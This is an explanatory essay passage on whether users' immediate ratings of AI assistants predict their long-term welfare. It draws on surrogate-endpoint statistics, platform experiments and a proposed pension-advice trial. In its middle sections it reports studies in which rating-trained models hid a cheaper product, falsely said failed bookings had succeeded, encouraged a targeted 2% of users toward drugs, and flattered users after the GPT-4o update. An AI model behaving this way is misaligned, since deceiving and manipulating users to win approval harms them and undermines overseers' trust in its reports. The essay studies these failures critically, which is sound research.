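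Training on immediate feedback may also have weakened the association between individuals' ratings and their utility. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher utility, but the researchers found no such correlation among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect this, because people can't tell good service from bad if the chatbot always says that the product is suitable. But no group used an untrained chatbot, so we don't know whether training on immediate feedback removed the correlation or training with hindsight created it.

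These results are some of the best evidence that a hindsight rating can reveal a problem that a quick one misses, but the setting favoured this result. The purchases were imaginary, so buyers never used the product. The whole study took about five minutes, and buyers learned a single fact that settled whether the product was suitable.

### Would a simulated café help?

Hindsight training can also fail when customers don't learn about better options they missed. In the researchers' example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. Her score was 770/950, or 0.81. Under a version of the method called partial hindsight, she learned that her dishwasher had the right racks but not that she could have paid $180 less, so the training did little to discourage the chatbot from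 hiding the cheaper option. The café owner could likewise look back on a choice without learning about a better alternative.

Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the simulated customer gets full information about all the products. This brought satisfaction and utility closer together. Full information is easy to provide when a product list exists, but for a career choice, someone would have to simulate the lives the person didn't choose.

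The researchers argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's beliefs, because nothing it says can change them. Training with a reward model still reached a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, though it did so less accurately than the larger model. But the simulator's existing mistakes can still distort training. If it wrongly predicts that nearly every café succeeds, replies that persuade people to open cafés will earn higher rewards. In the shop, the product list limits such mistakes.

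The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from ignoring everything after N periods shrinks in proportion to γᴺ, where γ is the weight a person gives each period relative to the one before. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a month, simulating two years reduces the maximum error to 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of what it would be with no hindsight. For someone who discounts it by 1% a month, the maximum error is still 79% of that level. Two simulated years of running a café could therefore omit most of what matters to a person who plans to run it for twenty.

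### Harm to a few users

The shop's chatbot misled customers in general, so even a small trial could find the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user ratings could produce harm that is much harder to find. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

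In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool, which the user couldn't see, failed. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. Even a sensible user would give this a thumbs up, because she wouldn't find out that the booking had failed until she reached the airport.

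In another experiment, users told the assistant about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users approve of replies that encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by using background information about each user. That information included hints that some users were gullible, but the result held when the researchers used other cues.

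If ratings were a good guide to welfare for 98% of users and a terrible one for the other 2%, the correlation across all users would hardly reveal the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained on the ratings and the same model before that training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. With the bookings, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant started talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

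All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can do if a small group of users rewards harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. A user who has told an assistant about her savings, her marriage and her hopes for a café has given it a lot of information, which can improve the advice but also make it easier to slant.

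### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case from a commercial product. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

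OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the R = W + S model, this is like giving S more weight. OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

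The checks before release failed for a related reason. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which didn't measure sycophancy, and in the usual small trial with users. But a trial judged by people's approval can't be expected to catch a model that has become too good at winning it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

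Ratings still had some use here. OpenAI says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching in the two days after release, when it realised there was a problem. Thumbs ratings may work better for detecting problems than as a training target, because a developer who reads complaints can find out what caused them, while a training algorithm only makes similar answers less likely.

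### Do reward models still favour agreement?

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide a more recent test, along with a general rule for when training makes a behaviour more common. Let β be the strength of the training, meaning how far it moves the model towards high-reward answers. When β is small:

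change in a behaviour ≈ β × covariance of the behaviour and the reward

We take the covariance over the answers the model gave before training. The same rule applies to W. In the first row of the earlier table, the covariance of W and R is 1, so training raises W by about β. In the last row it is -0.2, so training lowers W by about 0.2β while raising S by 2.8β.

For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, the effect of training also depends on how common the behaviour was beforehand. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward one unit higher than every correcting one. If half the answers agree at first, training with β = 1 raises the share to 73%. If only 1% agree at first, the same training raises the share to 2.7%, and stronger training with β = 3 raises it to 17%. A slightly biased reward therefore has only a small effect on a model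 that already answers accurately whatever the user believes, but the effect grows as training gets stronger.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

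They then had an ordinary model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction, and choosing from more answers made the result less sycophantic and more truthful. On a large minority, the reward favoured agreement, and choosing from more answers had the opposite effect. A related model trained with full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version without it.

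*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another won't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because any misconception in the prompt is likely to be her own. If they are right, this partly offsets the advantage users have as raters from knowing their own lives. The woman who asks about the café, for example, may be the person most convinced that it will make money.

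The public reward models may not resemble the ones that leading companies use. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, and it showed little tendency to favour replies that could lead users astray. Their test covered personal conversations and a different kind of harm, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about the public models. Together, the two findings suggest that the problem persists in some current reward models and that developers can avoid making it worse. We can't tell from either finding how common the problem is in the assistants people use now.

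Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with a one-unit advantage for agreement, the penalty is one unit. They haven't tested this exact correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know that the user is wrong. This is feasible for a trivia question, but when a user says that her café will succeed, nobody yet knows whether she is wrong.

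## When can a short-term measure stand in for a later outcome?

A developer can't wait two years to see a café's accounts before releasing each new model. Medical researchers have the same problem, because a trial that waits to see who survives can take many years. They often use an early measure, called a surrogate, that changes sooner, such as tumour size, to predict the result they care about. Statisticians have spent decades working out when it is safe to rely on a surrogate.

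### A surrogate that failed

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing them also saved lives.

According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, the trial enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, and gave 755 of them one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. People taking the drugs had 3.6 times the placebo group's risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times its risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

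The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances. A doctor who checked only for extra beats would have thought the treatment was going well.

According to the review of flecainide, this result should not be applied to every kind of heart disease, since the trial enrolled an unusually high-risk group. Likewise, evidence that a surrogate works for one treatment and one group of people may not apply to other treatments or groups.

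### The Prentice criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice formally defined a surrogate as valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it affects the later outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out four conditions for checking this. To apply them to assistants, let Z be the assistant a person uses, R her rating and W her later outcome. P(W | Z) is the probability of each outcome among people who used assistant Z.

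1. P(W | Z) ≠ P(W): the assistants lead to different later outcomes.
2. P(R | Z) ≠ P(R): the assistants get different ratings.
3. P(W | R) ≠ P(W): ratings help to predict later outcomes.
4. P(W | R, Z) = P(W | R): once we know someone's rating, knowing which assistant she used tells us nothing more about her outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires the rating to capture everything about the choice of assistant that matters for the outcome. In CAST, extra heartbeats did not meet this condition. Fewer extra beats normally meant a lower risk of death, so if the beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, fewer people on the drugs would have died.

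Meeting all four conditions is enough to satisfy Prentice's definition if the rating is a thumbs up or down, but not always if the scale has more than two options. For example, an assistant might get more ratings at both ends of the scale without changing the average later outcome.

Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the conditions with a trial of interferon, a drug that doctors hoped would slow an eye disease. The later outcome was whether a patient had lost at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was whether the patient had lost at least two lines after six months. The drug turned out to be harmful, and the surrogate would have shown this six months earlier. After six months, 54% of patients taking the drug had lost at least two lines, compared with 37% on placebo. After a year, 54% had lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

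To check the fourth condition, we compare patients who had the same result at six months:

| Result at six months | Lost three lines by one year, placebo | Lost three lines by one year, interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost two lines or more | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

The condition requires the two percentages in each row to be equal. They are nearly equal in the second row but differ by about 9 points in the first. Because there are so few patients, that difference is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from -7 to 24 points. Buyse and Molenberghs treat the condition as satisfied, but the data are also consistent with quite a large effect of the drug that the six-month result missed.

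This is a general problem with the fourth condition, which is a claim of no difference, because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, and requiring the lower confidence limit to exceed a threshold such as 50% or 75%. Buyse and Molenberghs object that a trial can meet this requirement only if the treatment has an enormous effect on the later outcome, which is rare.

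### Two kinds of association

Buyse and Molenberghs recommend two quantities instead. One is the individual-level association between the surrogate and the later outcome, after adjusting for treatment. The other is the treatment's effect on the later outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate.

In the eye trial, early loss of vision predicted later loss, and the drug had similar effects on both. Patients who had lost two lines on the eye chart at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three lines by one year. The drug multiplied the odds of the early loss by 2.01 and the odds of the later loss by 1.93, so the ratio of the later effect to the early one, on the log scale, is about 0.94. We would hope for effects of nearly the same size when the surrogate is an earlier measurement of almost the same outcome.

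A single trial gives only one such ratio, so it can't show whether the next treatment will have a similar one. Researchers therefore measure the trial-level association by checking, across many trials, whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

The two associations can have opposite signs. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to assistant A or B, and half of each group are cheerful by temperament. Cheerful people give higher ratings and report better lives two years later, whichever assistant they used. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and the numbers are invented.

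| | Rating of A | Later outcome with A | Rating of B | Later outcome with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful people | 80 | 70 | 85 | 68 |
| Gloomy people | 50 | 50 | 55 | 48 |
| Average | 65 | 60 | 70 | 58 |

Among users of A, a rating 30 points higher goes with an outcome 20 points better, and the same is true among users of B. The correlation between ratings and outcomes across all users is about 0.97, so someone who saw only that figure would think ratings were an excellent guide to long-run welfare.

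But switching from A to B raises ratings by 5 points and lowers the later outcome by 2. A developer who predicted this effect from the pattern among individuals would multiply 5 by 20/30 and expect the later outcome to improve by about 3.3 points. Real people would vary more and the correlation would be lower, but a larger sample wouldn't correct the mistake.

The researchers have to compare the two groups' later outcomes to see that B was worse. Adjusting for how cheerful people were at the start wouldn't reveal this.

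### The surrogate paradox

In the example, assistant B raises ratings, people who give higher ratings fare better, and B still does harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites work by VanderWeele on how it can arise when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, as cheerfulness does in this example.

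The paradox can also arise when the treatment affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the short-term measure. The heart drugs reduced extra beats but also caused fatal rhythms. Similarly, an assistant could explain leases more clearly but leave out the cost of breaking one early. The clearer explanations would raise its ratings and help people somewhat, but the omission would harm them more than the clarity helped.

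A short-term measure can also improve while the average outcome gets worse because the people whose measure improves may not be the people who benefit from the improvement. Suppose a new assistant raises understanding of leases by 10 points for the 60% of users who have rented premises before, and lowers it by 5 points for the 40% who haven't. The experienced tenants have solicitors, so understanding more doesn't change their outcome. For the others, each point of understanding improves the outcome by one unit. Average understanding rises by 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 5 = 4 points, and understanding helps people on average, but the average outcome falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 units.

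*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For two assistants they amount to this:

- Among users of each assistant, people who give higher ratings tend to fare better.
- B's ratings are at least as high as A's along the whole scale, so that whatever score we pick, at least as large a share of B's users go above it.
- Among people who give the same rating, B's users fare at least as well as A's.

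This works because we can get from A to B in two steps. First, we raise the ratings of A's users to match B's. By the first two conditions, the predicted outcomes can't get worse. Then, at each rating, we replace A's outcomes with B's. By the third condition, this can't make outcomes worse either.

The example of the cheerful and gloomy users meets the first two conditions but fails the third. On the straight line through each assistant's results, a rating of 80 corresponds to a later outcome of 70 with A and about 65 with B. Checking the third condition requires later outcomes for B, which the developer hoped not to need.

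A short-term measure can be reliable on average and still miss harm to some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment worsens nobody's surrogate (the short-term measure), and a better surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment harms some people through some other effect. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged some simulated users to take drugs, and those users gave it good ratings, so an average rating would not have protected them.

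### Combining several early measures

A single early measure can easily miss something that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the later outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and includes each person's treatment and early measures, but it is too soon to observe their later outcomes. The second includes people's early measures and later outcomes, but not which treatment they received.

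They use the second set to work out how the early measures predict the later outcome. Then they apply this prediction to everyone in the experiment and compare the average for the two treatments. If the prediction is a straight-line formula, the estimated effect is:

effect on later outcome = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2) + ...

Each γ is the difference in the later outcome associated with one extra point on that measure, holding the others fixed. Suppose the measures are a rating and a short next-day quiz on the costs of running a café. Each rating point predicts 0.1 units of later outcome, and each quiz point predicts 0.5. If assistant B raises ratings by 5 points but lowers quiz scores by 5, the estimated effect on the later outcome is 0.1 × 5 - 0.5 × 5 = -2, a harm we would have missed by using the rating alone.

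The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. M stands for the early measures, X for a person's background before the experiment, and P for the dataset they are in. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and we hold fixed everything after the vertical bar.

- **Unconfounded treatment:** Z ⊥ (W₀, W₁, M₀, M₁) | X. The subscripts mark the results a person would have with each assistant. Which assistant she gets must not depend on how she would respond to it, apart from differences in background that we can adjust for. Random assignment guarantees this.
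- **Surrogacy:** Z ⊥ W | M, X. This is Prentice's fourth condition again, with several measures instead of one.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ W | M, X. People with the same background and early measures must have the same distribution of later outcomes in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues use an online advertisement to show how the method can fail. Suppose people who clicked on a company's past advertisements often bought the product, because those advertisements were informative. The company then tries a clickbait advertisement. Clicks rise, and the old pattern predicts more sales, but the new visitors have no interest in buying. Also measuring how long people stay on the website should reduce the error, because visitors who feel tricked tend to leave.

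### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points.

To test whether Riverside's later results could have been predicted from early data, Athey and colleagues set those results aside. They used data on 13,725 people from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full nine years. They then applied the prediction to Riverside and compared it with a simpler estimate, which assumes that the effect so far will continue.

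| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure of 6.4, while the simpler estimate was nearly twice as large. The programme's effect appeared quickly and then faded. The index allowed for this because, in the other three places too, having a job early on only partly predicted having one years later.

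Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the programme affected later employment except through the early measures. They estimated the leftover effect at 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the data are compatible with a leftover effect of up to about 2 points. The comparability assumption failed, since people in Riverside had a later employment rate about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results. The index evidently still worked despite this small violation.

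The result depends heavily on these assumptions. When Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. When they drop comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

This success came under favourable conditions. The early measures included employment itself, so the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average that the index was predicting. A quick rating isn't part of a café owner's long-run welfare in that way. Athey and colleagues also had the nine-year results, so they could see that six quarters were enough and one was far too few. Someone using the method on a new programme would have to learn how many quarters are enough from earlier studies, and Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have passed such tests.

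### What online platforms have learned

Online companies run experiments on a much larger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, mostly lasting from a few days to three months. The platforms usually want to know how a change will affect use or revenue much later.

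The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. Researchers at Netflix found that in 95% of 200 experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. This is reassuring, but two months isn't very long, and agreement could be high partly because most proposed changes are rejected.

The exceptions matter more for assistants. One group involves changes to the quality of what people see:

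- Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, and after two years they were less active.
- YouTube gave "trashy" videos a lower ranking. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

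In each case, the early measure rewarded something that people eventually tired of or stopped trusting. The same might happen with flattery, though in the Ibrahim trial it still appealed to people after three weeks.

Google's advertising team predicted one such delayed effect, "ads blindness", in which people who have seen too many poor advertisements learn to ignore them (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). To separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing more advertisements, the team showed two groups different advertisements for months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had experienced before.

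After running a number of these studies, each about three months long, Hohnhold and colleagues could predict the long-term change from early measures. The best predictor was the quality of the advertisements people had seen, which they measured in their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) by the advertisements' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. The predictions worked for changes in which advertisements people saw and how many, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict.

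The experts at the workshop generally preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from observing users, because a user's traits or circumstances can affect both the short-term measure and the later outcome. For example, someone with plenty of free time uses a platform more both this week and next year, whatever the platform does. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods based on observing users sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

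But past experiments can mislead too. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people between two copies of assistant A and, by chance, the first group has 55 cheerful people and the second has 45. With the numbers from the earlier table, the first copy's average rating is 3 points higher and its later outcome is 2 points better, even though the copies are identical. Over many such experiments, differences in ratings would seem to predict differences in outcomes almost perfectly. Sigerson and colleagues describe several corrections. One is to split the people in each experiment at random, then measure the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on outcomes in the other, so that a chance imbalance in one half doesn't affect both numbers.

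The platforms' evidence is mostly about whether people keep using a product, which can be a poor guide to what they get from it, as the two-selves model showed. This evidence supports the statistical methods, but it can't establish how well ratings predict anyone's welfare.

### Would the assumptions hold for ratings?

Unconfounded treatment is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because a company can randomly assign users to assistants. But random assignment only protects comparisons that include everyone in each group, so it doesn't remove the bias that arises when users choose whether to rate a response.

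Side-by-side votes have a different problem because the voter reads both replies. If she compares two replies about the café, either could affect what she does next. Her vote therefore can't serve as an early measure for one assistant the way her blood pressure could for one drug. Researchers would need one group to vote and others to use only one assistant each, and could then learn only about the trial-level association.

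Surrogacy is harder to defend because it fails whenever an answer affects someone's life in a way that their rating doesn't reflect, as with the false booking confirmations and the lower social satisfaction after three weeks of sycophancy.

Liang and colleagues' shopping trial comes close to a direct test. Its two chatbots received nearly equal immediate ratings, but customers of the one trained on immediate feedback fared much worse, which suggests that the ratings didn't capture everything that mattered.

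Adding more measures would help only if they covered different ways a reply could affect the later outcome. If someone doesn't know that the rent is missing, her ratings of whether the reply was helpful, honest and trustworthy, all given at the same moment, will be wrong for the same reason. A quiz the next day or a record of what she did the following week would be more likely to reveal the problem. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about schooling, which may raise earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, so mathematics scores alone would miss much of its effect.

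The way developers work may weaken the comparability assumption more than any other. Suppose researchers follow people who rated an assistant for two years and find that each extra rating point goes with 0.2 extra units of the later outcome. If the company releases a model every six months, it will have released four more by the time the result arrives. The new models may have learned to earn ratings in other ways, particularly if their developers trained them on ratings. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on platforms. A team notices that people who return on day seven tend to be active on day sixty, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people then return on day seven, but their return no longer predicts activity on day sixty in the same way.

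If users' standards keep rising, as they seem to have done on Arena, a score of 70 this year may reflect a better answer than a 70 did two years ago. Rising standards should affect side-by-side choices less.

When comparability fails, the error grows with the change in the early measure. In the straight-line case, it equals the error in γ multiplied by that change. Suppose each extra rating point is predicted to go with a gain of 0.2 units, but for the new model it really goes with a loss of 0.1. The prediction is then wrong by 0.3 units for an update that raises ratings by 1 point, and by 3 units for one that raises them by 10. An old validation is therefore least reliable for the updates that raise ratings most, so a sudden jump in approval is a good reason to run a longer trial before release. If surrogacy fails, however, the error can be large even when ratings don't change, because an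 update can do harm by a separate route.

The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that a surrogate works best among experiments of the same kind. Sigerson and colleagues suggest judging whether experiments are of the same kind by how each change has its effect. This gives some idea of which early measures could stay useful when the model changes. A person who knows her rent is due every month is less likely to run out of money, and that link depends on her lease and bank balance, whichever assistant told her about the rent. But the link between a rating of 80 and her finances depends on why she gave that rating. She might give one model an 80 because its reply was clear about costs, and the next model an 80 because its reply praised her courage.

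## How could the ratings used for a decision-support system be validated?

Choosing a pension fund is easier to study in a trial than opening a café, because few people open cafés and no two are alike. Thousands of employees face nearly the same pension choice every month, it matters to them, and pension providers keep records for decades. An assistant that helps with the choice is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or advises the person who makes the final decision.

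Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind for *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, showed each person one of two portfolios recommended by an AI model, and let them revise their choice. The experiment took about 20 minutes. To validate ratings, researchers would need more systems, real pensions and a much longer follow-up.

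### A trial of pension advice

The researchers first need to choose one target outcome and write it down before seeing any data, even though no standard of welfare will satisfy everyone. The target could be the retirement income a person can expect, given the amount of risk she said she would accept. They can also measure regret and life satisfaction, but shouldn't make either one the target after seeing the results. Five outcomes measured on four dates give 20 results, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the systems were identical.

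Next they choose pairs of systems that answer differently. One pair could be a system that recommends a fund immediately and one that first asks about debts and other savings. Another could be a system that supports whatever the person already leans towards and one that argues against it. A third could be the same model before and after training on ratings. Some pairs should be likely to get equal ratings, to test whether outcomes can differ when ratings don't.

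Ten pairs in which no system appears twice require 20 systems. Five systems can also form ten pairs, but only four of those comparisons are independent, because the differences between the fifth system and each of the other four determine the rest.

The researchers then randomly assign each new employee to one system. They ask a random fifth of each group for quick ratings right after the conversation. They don't ask the rest, because being asked can change how people think about the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their own chatbot conversations at the time and again later, and one said the repeated questions had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was. Using different people for ratings and outcomes also keeps a chance imbalance between the groups from affecting both. The researchers follow the raters too, to check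 whether each person's rating predicts her own outcome.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) shows what the ratings could look like. People discussed a health question of their own with two chatbots, for at least three minutes each. They rated each chatbot on six qualities, including helpfulness and ease of use, and said which they would prefer for a future topic. In the pension trial, people who used one system can give it a score or a thumbs up. Side-by-side votes have to come from other employees, whose pensions the trial doesn't count, because these voters read both systems' advice.

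Everyone answers the same follow-up questions after a day, a month, a year and two years. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead asked for a second rating when a related email arrived. This can reach people just after something has happened, but someone who ignored the advice may never receive such an email. Of their 182 conversations, 111 had no second rating.

Finally, the researchers plot one point for each pair, with the difference in ratings on the horizontal axis and the difference in the target outcome on the vertical axis. They calculate both differences by subtracting in an order they fixed beforehand. If ratings are a good guide, systems with a larger lead in ratings will tend to have a larger lead in outcomes.

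### What to measure later

A life-satisfaction question covers everything in a person's life, so one decision may hardly affect the answer. A 30-year-old who picks a bad pension fund won't feel the consequences for decades. The same question would be more useful in a trial of treatments for knee pain, which people notice every time they climb the stairs.

Doctors have a more specific instrument, the Decision Regret Scale, developed in 2003. People say how far they agree with five statements, which include "It was the right decision" and "The choice did me a lot of harm", as *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* quotes them. Each answer scores from 1 to 5, with the scoring arranged so that 5 always means the most regret. The total is then:

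regret = (average answer - 1) × 25

The regret score runs from 0 to 100. Suppose someone gives mildly favourable answers to four statements, scoring 2 each, and a neutral answer to the fifth, scoring 3. Her average is 2.2 and her regret score is 30. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* counts any score above 25 as high regret, which seems harsh for someone who mostly thinks she chose well. A trial should compare average regret scores instead of counting the people who score above 25.

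The scale also seems usable outside medicine. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, tested it on 2,534 Italian university students and found that answers to the five items were still consistent with one another. But the students were imagining choices such as whether to watch a film or clean the house, so the study is weak evidence that the scale would work for regret over a pension.

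The timing of a regret survey can also affect its results. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people recalling the past week mostly regretted things they had done, while people looking back over a year more often regretted things they hadn't done. So an assistant that told people to leave their pension alone might do better in a survey after one week, while one that told them to change it might do better in a survey years later. In Diotaiuti and colleagues' own data, people with a rational decision-making style also reported more regret than spontaneous people. An assistant that encourages careful comparison could raise regret simply by making people more aware of what they gave up.

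Researchers could also measure each person's progress towards a goal she writes down before the conversation, such as retiring at 62 on two-thirds of her salary. Recording the goal first prevents an assistant from improving its results by talking her into an easier one. She might still have a good reason to change it, for example after learning that she would have to save half her pay. The researchers should therefore ask about her goal again after a month and report progress towards both the original and any revised goal.

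Pension records show which fund a participant chose, what she pays in fees and whether she switched, but not whether she lies awake worrying about the stock market. They don't depend on her memory or her wish to please the researchers, and they remain available if she stops answering surveys.

The last option is to show people the same answer again and ask for a new rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had people rate 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart. Trust changed for 40 of the conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom told her that their employer had repealed the policy.

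These results are preliminary. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, and the fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the p-value was still 0.068, presumably because they came from only a few people.

Asking people to rate the same advice again later directly tests whether their approval lasts, but that alone can't validate the quick rating. For example, someone who never learns that the recommended fund charges high fees may give the advice five stars both times.

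### Good decisions and good luck

If a trial scored only the final balances, the assistant that happened to recommend what did well would get the best score. But a person can choose a sensible fund just before the market falls, or gamble her pension on one company and double it.

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the aggressive recommended portfolio had an expected return 3.12 percentage points per year higher than the conservative one, but was much riskier. Using the paper's figures and its assumption that the products' returns are independent, we calculate that the aggressive portfolio would do worse than the conservative one in about 35 years out of 100. Even after ten years, it would have more than a one-in-ten chance of being behind.

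Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in the trial lives through the same market. If shares fall during those two years, they fall for all 2,000 people who received the aggressive advice.

The researchers can instead score each decision by its likely results, given what anyone could have known at the time. Choi and colleagues did this with expected return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio (the expected return above that of a nearly riskless product, divided by the volatility). People who saw the aggressive advice had higher expected returns and more risk, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios didn't detectably differ. Whether either group was better off therefore depends on how much risk its members wanted.

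*AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulates how households would spend, save and invest if they followed a language model's advice. Researchers could run each pension decision through thousands of simulated market histories and use the average result. For a treatment, they could ask how similar patients usually fare with each option, since a patient who chose well may still have a rare complication. They could then check how well those results match what the patient said she cared about.

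But this kind of score depends on its assumptions. Choi and colleagues calculated a better Sharpe ratio for the conservative portfolio, but the aggressive one had the better ratio when they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of products. A trial should therefore test the score under several reasonable assumptions and also report what actually happened to people's money.

People can't easily supply the score themselves. In the same experiment, 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation. Choi and colleagues calculated that this was true for 3%.

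### When people don't notice or stop minding

Two years later, someone in a bad fund may feel happy with it, perhaps because she has never compared it with another or has got used to expecting a smaller pension. People also tend to defend their own choices, so she may say it was the right decision partly to avoid admitting a mistake.

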